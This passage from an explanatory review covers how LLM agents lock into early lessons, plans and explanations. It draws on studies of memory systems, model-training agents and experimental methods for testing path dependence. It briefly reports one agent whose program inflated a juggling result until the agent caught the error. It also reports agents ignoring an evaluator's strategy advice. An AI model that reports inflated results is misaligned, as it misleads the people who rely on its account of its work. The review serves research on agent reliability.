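Some agents corrected their own notes. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that it couldn't place the rock anywhere. In its second hour, it tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire. Agent 10 had recorded that it juggled two blocks for ten rounds. Later in the same hour, it seemed to complete 50 rounds in 2.4 seconds and realised this was impossible, because a throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been grabbing the blocks again immediately after releasing them.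 It fixed the program, completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds and corrected its notes.

Agent 5 made the opposite mistake. In its sixth hour, it correctly suggested that the higher throws happened because a block picks up some of the thrower's speed. It then abandoned the idea and didn't confirm it until its 23rd hour.

Agents 9 and 10 found their errors when they tried the same thing again. Agent 7's note discouraged a retry by recommending a different action. The hot stove effect can continue this way after the original experience has left the context.

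### When agents ignore their own lessons

A false lesson does no harm if the agent ignores it, and agents often do. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' stored experience and measured whether their performance changed. They tested four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments.

Emptying stored trajectories or replacing them with unrelated ones lowered success on most tasks. Doing the same to condensed lessons (rules and summaries) usually made little difference. In some tests, the researchers replaced the lessons with strings such as "%$#&" and got similar results.

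The trajectories might have distracted the agents from the lessons, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, which provides only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols had little effect and sometimes slightly improved results. The agents seemed to benefit more from having a block of text in that position than from its content.

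Zhao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many lessons were too vague to guide an action, and on factual questions the models often knew enough without them. The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models. The record of the current task had the most influence, while condensed lessons consistently had little.

Nakayashiki's results seem to conflict with this, since lessons from a chance failure led some readers to choose the worse tool. But that experiment measured a single choice, while Zhao and colleagues mostly measured success on whole tasks, which can stay the same if a lesson improves some choices and worsens others. A lesson about which of two tools to call is also more specific than much of the advice in Zhao and colleagues' study.

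Zhao and colleagues did find that lessons caused harm on some web tasks, where an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, distraction from the goal by the lesson caused 62–79% of these failures, and reliance on a wrong assumption in the lesson caused only 8–13%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrong assumptions caused 27–33%. Distraction could therefore explain part of the benefit Wang and colleagues found from discarding guidance.

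If agents follow trajectories more closely than rules, editing the rules may leave the stronger influence in place. A developer who wants the invoice assistant to reconsider B might do better to add a few trajectories in which B worked than to add a rule recommending B.

### When the tasks change

Later experience can also overwrite an early lesson. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents that used Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of tasks in blocks of 50. The kind of task changed between blocks without notice. For example, one series moved between three databases, and another went from database queries to requests that required other software tools.

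The researchers compared three ways of learning. ReasoningBank retrieves the lesson from the most similar past task. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions that the agent reads on every task. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the instructions, notes and program code, and keeps only edits that improve accuracy on validation tasks.

For each kind of task, they measured

plasticity = accuracy at the end of its own block − accuracy at the start of the series

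stability = −(average loss before its block + loss after its block)

The loss before a block is how far accuracy falls below its starting level while the agent trains on other tasks. The loss after a block is how much accuracy the agent has lost by the end of the series. A stability of 0 means no loss. The table shows averages over four series, in percentage points.

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Final gain |
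|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | −4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | −2.1 | 1.4 |

Early rules sometimes harmed performance on tasks the agent had not yet seen. In one series, GEPA wrote instructions for database work that required the agent to look things up before answering. On requests with missing details, the agent then tended to search for them when it should have asked the user. Its accuracy on these requests fell to 6.8 percentage points below its starting level. After 50 training tasks of this kind, accuracy rose to 14.0 points above the starting level, so the early harm was not locked in.

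Later blocks also displaced useful early lessons. In the series with three databases, GEPA's accuracy on the first database was 7.5 points above its starting level after the first block. By the end of the series, it was 2.0 points below that starting level, and the share of the strategy text from the first block had fallen from 100% to 40%. Giving the agent a constant mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. In the longest series, GEPA's final gain was 5.8 points with separate blocks and 0.9 points with an even mixture.

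ReasoningBank doesn't rewrite shared instructions, but its search can retrieve the wrong lesson. In one series, the agent had to ask for missing details in the first block and act immediately on complete requests in the second. The two kinds of request looked so alike that the closest matches had an average similarity of about 0.84, both within a kind and between kinds. By the end, the search retrieved a lesson from the other kind of task for 52% of requests with missing details. The agent's gain on these requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

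Meta-Harness came closest to lock-in. In two of the series, its validation check rejected at least half of proposed edits, so the agent's files did not change during later blocks. This protected what it had learned earlier but left it slow to adapt. Without the check, its stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the series with three databases and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the one with missing details. The longest series had only 200 tasks, too few to tell whether an agent with such a check would remain stuck or eventually accept a better rule.

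## How agents commit to an early plan in long projects

An agent can also keep accurate notes and fail to act on them. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was training a small language model to write code. The agent noted in its journal that its training method had stopped producing gains, and a second model that checked its work advised it to abandon the method, but it kept trying new versions of it.

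*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test behind this study. An agent has ten hours and one processor to train a base model, which has only been pretrained, to score higher on a target such as school-level maths problems. The agent may use almost any method.

### Strategy and execution

Lim and colleagues divide the agent's decisions into two levels. Strategy covers the training algorithm, the data source and the order of training stages. Execution covers everything else, such as the learning rate, the data format and bug fixes. For example, an agent might use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written examples. Switching to reinforcement learning would change its strategy, but doubling the learning rate would change only its execution.

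If an agent never leaves its first strategy, the distance between its score and the best possible score has two parts:

total gap = (best score with any strategy − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − agent's score)

Suppose the best possible score is 70, SFT can reach at most 55, and the agent reaches 48. The agent falls 22 points short, 15 because of strategy and 7 because of execution. Better tuning can recover the 7 points but none of the 15. In practice, nobody knows the best possible score or the highest score SFT can reach, so the formula describes the possible losses but can't be used to measure them.

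### How rarely agents changed strategy

The study covers 1,338 trajectories from three agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model edit files and run commands. In 900 of them, the agent started training a model. Lim and colleagues compared each training run with the next one in the same trajectory and found that the strategy changed in 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). The algorithm changed in 35 of those 74 pairs, the data source in 38 and the training stages in one.

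The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers could identify the data source in only 1,401 pairs. The 38 changes are 2.7% of those pairs. If the same rate held everywhere, the overall figure would be about 3.7%, which is still low.

The table shows how each framework's agents usually began, among the 814 trajectories where the first strategy was clear.

| Framework | Most common first strategy | Share that began this way | Later pairs with a strategy change |
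|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SFT of all the weights | 71.9% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | SFT of a small set of added weights | 89.5% | 1.6% |
| OpenCode | SFT of all the weights | 66.4% | 0.4% |

These defaults depended on the agent rather than the task. In all 28 combinations of benchmark and base model, Claude Code was more likely than Codex CLI to train all the weights, and Codex CLI was more likely to train only a small set of added weights. But both methods trained the model to imitate written examples, and Rank and colleagues found that every agent they tested relied mainly on this approach, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only Claude-based agents used any reinforcement learning, and always after a first stage of SFT.

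Agents rarely changed strategy, even when their first one was failing. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, final scores stayed close to zero, yet no framework had a rate of strategy changes above 10.6%.

Changing the algorithm didn't always help. Among the 16 trajectories where the agent changed its algorithm, one model's win rate on a writing test rose from about 8% to 16.7%, while another's score on a similar test fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Of the 35 changes, 15 were returns to SFT.

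### Adding experience and reasoning

Lim and colleagues then tested whether agents stayed with their first strategy because they lacked experience. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the benchmarks GSM8K (school-level maths), HumanEval (programming) and AIME 2025. They gave the agent a journal for its results, a library of advice drawn from training software, and a second model, the evaluator, which examined its work and made suggestions.

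With these aids, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the developer's finished version of that model, compared with 48.6% without them. It followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy.

The 21 suggestions came from one trajectory per benchmark and include repeats, because the researchers counted a suggestion each time the evaluator made it. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports. The agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and trained 14 versions with SFT instead.

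On AIME 2025, the agent started with reinforcement learning, and the evaluator suggested three times that it add a short SFT stage first. The agent ignored this advice too, so it wasn't simply avoiding reinforcement learning.

More reasoning didn't lead to new strategies either. The agent with the extra aids used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the agent without them. On GSM8K, about 90% of its improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer.

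The extra tokens came together with the journal, the library and the evaluator, so this test didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Rank and colleagues varied the reasoning setting directly. A higher setting lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's average score from 19.7 to 17.2 but raised GPT-5.3 Codex's from 13.8 to 17.8. They didn't report whether the setting affected how often the agents changed strategy.

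### Human guidance before and during a run

In another experiment, a human reviewed the agent's plan for AIME 2025 before training began. The agent first proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer asked for a minimal SFT stage to teach the answer format, followed by reinforcement learning. The agent revised its plan, found that the base model could already produce the format, and skipped SFT.

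The agent could therefore carry out a strategy it had not proposed, and even adapt it. But it held on to the new strategy just as firmly. It reached its best score within the first few training runs, and most later runs scored zero. It kept adjusting the same few settings without going back to its best model or reconsidering the plan.

Lim and colleagues also tried intervening partway through a project. They took one finished trajectory per benchmark and made forks, which are copies restarted from a saved point with one thing changed. In one fork, they told the agent to switch to a named alternative that used reinforcement learning. In another, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. Each fork had as much time left as the original run had at that point.

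The last column of the table gives the average of three other runs with the same journal, library and evaluator, but no human guidance.

| Benchmark | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch | Average of three other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 77.3% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1.7 of 30 |

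The instruction to switch improved all three results, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When asked to reconsider, the agent kept SFT in every case and adjusted only the data or settings. Reminding an agent that it can change its mind may therefore not be enough to make it abandon an early plan.

The gains look less impressive when compared with the last column. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the original runs were well below average for this agent, and the switch raised them no higher than the level other runs reached without guidance. In another GSM8K run that started from a similar score, Claude Code reached about 65% in four hours with SFT alone. Much of the 17-point shortfall could therefore have come from poor execution, which switching happened to fix.

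Each benchmark also had only one fork of each kind, and all the forks used the same small base model. The researchers chose the alternatives and when to switch after seeing how the original runs ended. The forks show that the agent could have reached a better result from the same point, but not that switching usually helps.

The experiments also may not reflect the newest agents. The researchers used Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either varied too much between runs or had been trained on the test questions.

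### A habit from training or an early accident?

The agents chose their default strategy before training anything, so no early result could have misled them. The preference probably came from the agents' own training. Rank and colleagues note that SFT is common on the internet and therefore in the text language models learn from. The agents resemble the models that nearly always visited planet X first.

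*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found that agents may also keep an answer that their data no longer supports. The researchers edited biological data to remove the evidence for the benchmark's correct answers. Claude agents noticed that the evidence was missing but still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Agents often kept the original answer even when the data pointed to a different one. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

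However, a habit of using SFT doesn't fully explain the results of Lim and colleagues' experiments. On AIME 2025, one agent began with reinforcement learning and another moved to it after the human review, and neither switched to SFT afterward. A habit may determine the first plan, while something else keeps the agent on whatever plan it is following. Lim and colleagues suggest that recent logs fill the context and leave little room for the agent to consider whether the plan is still worth more time.

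Some evidence suggests that chance events within a run matter too. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of the same agent on the same programming problem from the same starting point. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the differences persisted after much more computing. When a language model compared how the programs worked, they fell into five groups, which the researchers call idea basins, and each copy tended to stay in one.

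A shared habit can't explain why identical copies reached different outcomes. The copies could have differed from their first idea onward, because that idea depends partly on random sampling. The experiment therefore doesn't show that early results misled some of them.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of early experience. The researchers replayed part of an earlier run, including its tool calls and results, then let a new agent continue. In routine work such as building a predictive model, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate, while steps from failed runs left it close to normal. This suggests that a poor start didn't usually trap these agents, although some failed runs may have begun well, in which case the replayed steps weren't misleading.

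A better experiment would randomly assign both the first strategy and the first result. Some copies of an agent would start with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. Within each group, half would see an unusually good first score and half an unusually bad one, both taken from real training runs. All the copies would then receive the same, fuller results for both methods. The researchers would record which method each copy used in the second half of its budget.

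| What holds the agent back | Expected behaviour late in the run |
|---|---|
| A habit from training | Most copies return to SFT, whichever method they started with |
| Attachment to the current plan | Most copies keep the method they started with, whatever their first score |
| Too much weight on early results | Copies with a lucky first score keep their method and the others leave it, despite the later evidence |

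Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the size of each effect would show which matters most. In Lim and colleagues' data, the agent usually chose its own first strategy, so the first two predict the same behaviour.

### When an early explanation becomes fact

A plan often depends on an explanation of the situation, and that explanation may be wrong. *Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes "narrative lock-in", in which an agent forms a fluent, consistent explanation and mistakes it for established fact. The agent then uses that explanation to interpret new evidence and choose its next actions.

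The invoice assistant could make this mistake if tool A misread a digit and two totals didn't match. The assistant might conclude that the supplier had added a delivery charge and create a column for it. Later misreadings would look like more delivery charges. If a user asked the assistant to check its work, it might confirm that the charges added up without checking whether they existed.

*Let It Go* reports that user corrections, separate critic models and self-reflection often fail because they can start from the same false premise. It also reports reproducing and measuring the problem in experiments designed to trigger it, which covered eight kinds of task and four models.

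The proposed remedy, Nexus, separates supervision from the work. One part logs what the agent does, another keeps a structured record of the task's state, and a third compares the agent's claims with the evidence and intervenes when they don't match. In preliminary results, agents with Nexus spent less time on wrong paths and recovered more often. For the invoice assistant, such a system might detect that no invoice mentions a delivery charge.

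Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the Gemini model in Gemini Plays Pokémon became fixated on finding an item called TEA to get past a thirsty guard. The item exists only in later remakes, not in the original game the model was playing.

This false goal probably came from what the model had learned about the remakes, not from anything that happened early in the game. But the agent's own text could then reinforce such a goal. The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information spreads through the agent's goals and summaries. This poisoning could take a very long time to undo and left the model pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals.

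Scientific agents also often fail to revise their beliefs. Ríos-García and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of agents that used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. The agent changed a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of them. These models are now old, and a record without a revision isn't always a failure, since the first hypothesis can be right.

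### Making agents try other strategies

*TrainExplorer* (2026) is a system designed to prevent strategy lock-in in the same model-training task. Before training begins, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers and lists possible strategies. Three other agents then work in a loop:

1. One picks an earlier version of the training process and proposes a change to a single component, such as the data or the algorithm.
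2. One writes the code and trains the model.
3. One compares the result with the earlier version and records what the change did.

With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, TrainExplorer scored 39.02 on average, compared with 31.70 for Claude Code. It changed its training objective or data source between 37.5% of pairs of consecutive training runs, compared with 9.49% for Claude Code. These rates aren't directly comparable with Lim and colleagues' 2.1%, which uses a different definition.

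Switching more often may not have caused the better scores. TrainExplorer's procedure proposes changes to separate components, which produces more switches. In tests with one base model, the average score fell from 37.77 to 32.51 without the planning stage and to 34.22 without the rule of changing one component at a time. But planning could help by supplying a better first strategy, even if the agent never left it. Giving Claude Code the same list of strategies and measuring both its score and switching rate would help separate these effects.

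*TrainExplorer* also reports gains late in the ten-hour budget, when several other agents had stopped improving. *RSI-Master* (2026), which uses reviewers to redirect the research, reports a similar pattern over a longer budget. It gained 6.35 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, compared with 4.35 for Codex and 1.81 for Claude Code. Its developers caution that this difference alone doesn't show that the other agents were locked in.

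Cai and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that doesn't require a list of alternatives. At set points, their system makes four copies of the agent's files and starts a new conversation with each. The four conversations run separately for a while, and the system continues with the best one. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, over 11 tasks with the same total budget.

| Method | Average score |
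|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.45 |
| New conversation, same files | 0.55 |
| Several copies, conversation kept | 0.57 |
| Several copies, each with a new conversation | 0.71 |

Agents improved after starting a new conversation, which suggests that the old context was part of what held them back, even though it had been summarised regularly. The files can also keep an agent on its old path. In one run on a shape-packing problem, three of the four new copies stayed close to the old approach. The fourth tried something very different in its first submission and scored 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

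An agent that starts again from the same files can keep work that depends on a false assumption. *DeepRewind* (2026) addresses this for research agents by recording which claims, plans and draft passages depend on each early commitment. If new evidence contradicts a commitment, the system revises only the parts that depend on it. With a similar record, the invoice assistant could remove the nonexistent delivery charges without redoing the rest of the spreadsheet.

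### When it makes sense to keep the plan

Changing strategy takes time, and a new method may need hours of work before it produces anything. When Lim and colleagues asked the HumanEval agent to reconsider, it kept the same basic strategy, but its four new training runs still took nearly half of the remaining budget and left it with a lower score than the original run.

Early results can also be too noisy to justify a change. If a method produces a model that solves each AIME problem 5% of the time, the model will score 0 out of 30 in about 21% of tests (0.95³⁰). An agent that dropped a method whenever its model scored zero would often abandon one that worked.

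A long continuous run is sometimes the best choice. On a cipher-like puzzle, one of Cai and colleagues' 13 tasks, single long runs averaged 155.3 points, compared with 144.6 for their method of copying and restarting and 141.1 for the best of four shorter runs.

Committing early doesn't necessarily make an agent less accurate. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) told a Llama-based agent to commit to a reasoning strategy a few steps into a question. Its runs varied 28% less in length than when it was given the same amount of neutral filler text, while accuracy was about the same (90.8% and 90.2%). But consistency doesn't show that a plan is good. On 21 of the 94 questions in their main analysis, the agent was nearly always wrong and usually gave the same answer.

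The harm from a bad commitment depends partly on whether the agent can undo it. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts. Short-sighted first steps were the main reason they failed on longer paths, and considering more paths at once only delayed committing to a bad one. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) recommends long plans for familiar tasks where mistakes do little harm, and shorter ones for unfamiliar tasks with more at stake. Shorter plans require more calls to the model, but they let the agent react before taking many wrong steps.

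An agent that trains models can save its best version before it tries something else, so a failed switch costs only the improvement that more tuning would have brought. In the second half of its token use on GSM8K, Lim and colleagues' agent gained about 2.1 points. If another strategy had a chance p of adding 17.44 points and otherwise added nothing, trying it would be worthwhile on average when

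p × 17.44 > 2.1

A 13% chance would be enough to justify the switch. Switching would have made much less sense in the first few hours, when SFT was still producing large gains. Waiting too long is also a mistake, because a new strategy needs time to work. On AIME 2025, the reinforcement learning in the guided fork took about three and a half hours, so an agent that switched with three hours left could not have finished it.

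## How to test whether early experience made the difference

Suppose the invoice assistant still uses tool A on the fiftieth morning, and its log shows that tool B failed on the first. The early failure may have caused the habit. But the assistant could also have settled on A by chance much later, the invoices could have been ones that B handles badly, or the underlying model could have been biased toward A before it had any results. Reading the log more closely probably won't show which explanation is right. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best methods identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time.

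Researchers therefore have to run the agent again with something changed. The table lists five ways to do this, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What it isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat identical runs | How much outcomes vary by chance | When the important chance events happened |
| Shuffle the order of the tasks | The effect of order as a whole | Which early event mattered |
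| Change one early result | The effect of that result | The effects of other early events |
| Restart from a saved point | Whether a change at that point alters the rest of the run | How the agent got there |
| Remove one memory item | What that item contributes now | Other copies of the same belief, and where it came from |

### Repeating the same run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed in success rate by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Success rates still varied between runs at the least random output setting.

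Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different places, and only one fixed the bug. This doesn't prove that the early wording decided the outcome, because the runs could also have differed by chance at any later step.

Repeated runs are most useful for ruling out early luck. Luck is an unlikely cause if every copy develops the same habit despite different early experiences. If half the copies end up with habit A and half with habit B, chance played a part, and the other tests can help find where it had its effect.

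Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in their data, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

### Shuffling the order

If early experience matters, giving an agent the same tasks in a different order should change its behaviour. But when an agent chooses its own actions, those choices affect what it learns about, so shuffling its tasks changes its experiences as well as their order. For example, an assistant processing 50 invoices might try a method on a difficult invoice first, give up on the method, and never see the results it would have produced on the other 49.

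*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that scores its skills by counting successes and failures. Reordering a fixed set of results cannot change these counts, but early results affect which skills the agent changes, and therefore how it does on later tasks. The effect here was tiny. The agent solved 28 of 40 finance tasks in the original order and 27 in another.

To isolate the effect of order, a test has to keep the information the same. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) did this by giving models an ambiguous task and its clarification in different orders. The models ended up with equivalent information but did worse when they saw the ambiguous version first. The paper calls this only an initial sign of path dependence, because such effects can overlap with a bias towards recent text.

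### Separating order from chance

Agents given the same experiences in two different orders will produce different results even if order has no effect, because two runs of the same order also differ. To separate the effect of order from this variation between runs, a researcher needs to test several orders and run each one several times.

Suppose the measure is the share of the last 20 mornings on which the assistant uses B, and the researcher runs each order ten times. The variance between runs of the same order is 0.020, and the variance between the averages of the different orders is 0.010. Part of that 0.010 is chance, because an average of ten runs still has a variance of 0.020/10, or 0.002. The calculation is then

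variance due to order = 0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008

share due to order = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.020) = 29%

Order explains 29% of the variation between runs, and the other 71% comes from chance differences between runs with the same order. Separating the two requires more than one run per order. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio, the intraclass correlation, to measure how consistently agents answer the same question.

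The gap between the best and worst order is harder to interpret, since it tends to grow with the number of orders even if order makes no difference. A low share of variation between orders doesn't rule out early lock-in. If a chance failure on the first morning determines the outcome, and it is equally likely in every order, its effect will show up as variation within orders.

### What shuffling did to two memory systems

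Ye, Li and colleagues (2026, *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*) ran the most thorough test of order effects in agents with external memory. They tested ReasoningBank, which stores written lessons, and Agent Workflow Memory, which summarises successful runs as step-by-step workflows and puts all of them in the context.

The agents used GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks: WebArena (812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a forum), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer management software). The researchers ran every setting three times. They gave the memory systems the benchmark's own score for each task instead of a language model's noisier judgement. Some correct answers were still marked as wrong, which led to some irrelevant lessons.

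Results varied even without memory. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points, and with ReasoningBank the gap grew to 7.8. Across both systems and all 12 groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. Memory would be expected to have this effect if it carries chance events from one task to the next. But three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the pattern was weaker with two other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the variation in only five of 12 cases.

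Earlier studies had given agents the tasks in order of their ID numbers. Ye and colleagues found that the early tasks tended to be easier, so this order unintentionally acted as a curriculum. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the success rate of an agent without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. They therefore repeated the experiment with two shuffled orders.

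| | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Shuffling turned ReasoningBank's small benefit on WebArena into a loss of about 4.5 points. The benefit was not statistically significant even after six runs (p = 0.07). The loss was larger than the benefit and also appeared with two other models, though it was only one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On VisualWebArena, shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank's performance.

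The two shuffled orders produced nearly the same averages. The study is therefore good evidence that these agents benefited from meeting easy tasks first, but weak evidence that differences between random orders matter. When the variance calculation is applied to each site, order accounts for over 90% of ReasoningBank's variance on shopping tasks but only about 20% on map tasks. These shares are very imprecise because there were only three orders, one of them far from random.

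The pattern in the map tasks looked more like early lock-in. The map site sometimes failed to load its directions, so the agent estimated the distance from coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points along the surface of a sphere. The resulting answer was sometimes accepted, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The agent used the lesson more often in runs where it was saved earlier, but in those runs there were also more tasks left in which to use it. To control for this, researchers could insert the same lesson at different points and compare how often the agent uses it over the next 50 tasks.

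Ye and colleagues suspected that the memory systems had too little information about the tasks. Some lessons recommended programming interfaces, which the agent could not use because it had only a browser. Adding the grading criteria, error messages and a list of forbidden strategies to the lesson-writing step raised ReasoningBank's success rate in the first shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%. This was still lower than the rate without memory, so most of the harm remains unexplained.

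Other agents have been less sensitive to order. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) tested an agent that trained on its own successful household tasks as it worked. The agent succeeded on 78.3% of tasks in the default order, and on 78.7% and 78.2% in two shuffled orders. But copies of an agent can have the same average success rate and still have different habits, for example if half always use one tool and half always use another that works equally well.

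### Changing one early result

For a more precise test, a researcher can start many copies of the assistant in the same state, make them all try B on the first morning, and randomly assign half of them a success and half a failure. Random assignment makes the first result the only systematic difference between the groups. The researcher would need about 80 copies per group to detect a change from 20% to 40% in the share of copies using B on the fiftieth morning.

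If the copies choose their own tools after the first result, the test measures that result's total effect, including any evidence the assistant missed because it avoided B. If all copies instead see the same scripted results on the next 49 mornings, the test measures only how much weight the assistant gives the first result. An agent affected by the hot stove effect could pass the scripted test but fail the free-choice test. Nakayashiki's swapped lessons were a controlled change of this kind, but only one choice followed them.

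To find out whether early results matter more than later ones, the researcher also has to change a later result. For example, all copies could try B on both the first and the 25th morning, with the outcome assigned at random each time. Comparing the two effects only on the 50th morning would be misleading, because the later result has had less time to fade or build on itself. The researcher should also compare them the same number of mornings after each result.

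In *PATH-Bench* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues controlled whole blocks of experience instead of single results. They first measured which programming tasks helped or hindered a model on a chosen test task. Eight kinds of agent with external memory then worked through a block of five helpful tasks and a block of five harmful ones, in both orders. The agents attempted the test task before, between and after the blocks, without saving anything from it. Seven of the eight recovered when the helpful block came second, and five lost part of their earlier gain when the harmful block came second. Recent experience therefore mattered more than early experience in this test, although five tasks may be too few for a habit to become entrenched.

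### Restarting from a saved point

A fork lets a researcher ask whether an agent could still have changed course later in a run, as Lim and colleagues did when they told an agent to switch its training method. Restarting an agent also gives it new random choices, however, so it might do better for that reason alone. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this by restarting some copies with the agent's own original action:

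effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action replayed

It uses five continuations for each. This is enough to reveal a large effect, but a difference between one success and three could easily be due to chance.

Forking a run at an early step can make that step look more important than it is. Suppose a run failed, and the outcome depended only on step 2, where the agent makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. If the researcher restarts the run at step 2 and lets the agent choose again, it fails only 40% of the time. Restarting at step 1 gives the same failure rate, because the agent then goes through step 2 again. A researcher who restarted only from step 1 would wrongly conclude that the choice there had caused the failure.

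Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. In this example, a restart at step 3 would always fail, so the rule correctly selects step 2. Shah tested it only on small artificial examples with known answers. The rule is also less suited to a habit that builds up gradually over many mornings, with no single decisive step.

A saved state may also be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They continued each run with a fixed program instead of a language model, so every continuation should have matched the original if the saved state was complete. Nine of the 24 did not match when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did not match when tools failed 20% of the time.

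The saved files left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another but not with the original run. Comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers saved that position too, every continuation matched the original. A fork experiment should therefore include an unchanged copy and compare it with the original run.

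Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that editing an agent's history does not undo what the agent did to the world. If the assistant's first mistake corrupted the accounts, deleting that mistake from its context leaves it with corrupted accounts and no record of why. To measure the full effect, the researcher has to restart the run from a point before the mistake.

### Removing one memory item

Deleting a note shows what it contributes to the agent's present behaviour. Agent 2 built fewer towers after Cloos and colleagues erased its note about making extra blocks, but its scores on the other three goals did not change, so the deletion probably did not simply confuse the agent.

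If deleting a note has no effect, another note may contain the same belief. *MeClear* (2026) shows why testing notes separately can miss this. If the assistant has saved both "B is unreliable" and "always use A", it may keep using A after the researcher deletes either one, so the researcher also has to try deleting both together.

If an agent always retrieves the same number of notes, a developer cannot replace such experiments by comparing the logged success rates with different notes. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that these results cannot determine the value of each note. For example, if an agent always reads two notes and succeeds 80% of the time, the log would look the same whether it would succeed just as often without them or only 60% of the time, with each note adding ten points.

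Restoring an agent's old instructions does not necessarily restore its old behaviour either. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself and then reversed the edit, but the agent's responses still differed from those of an unedited copy. The 50 memory items it had collected while the edit was in place may have preserved the change. But almost any change to a model's context alters the wording of its responses, so the test also needs a comparison with a harmless edit of similar length.

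A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a note has no effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends equivalence testing, in which the researcher decides beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible. If the limit is five percentage points, the whole range of plausible effects must lie between −5 and +5.

### Keeping the memory and changing the question

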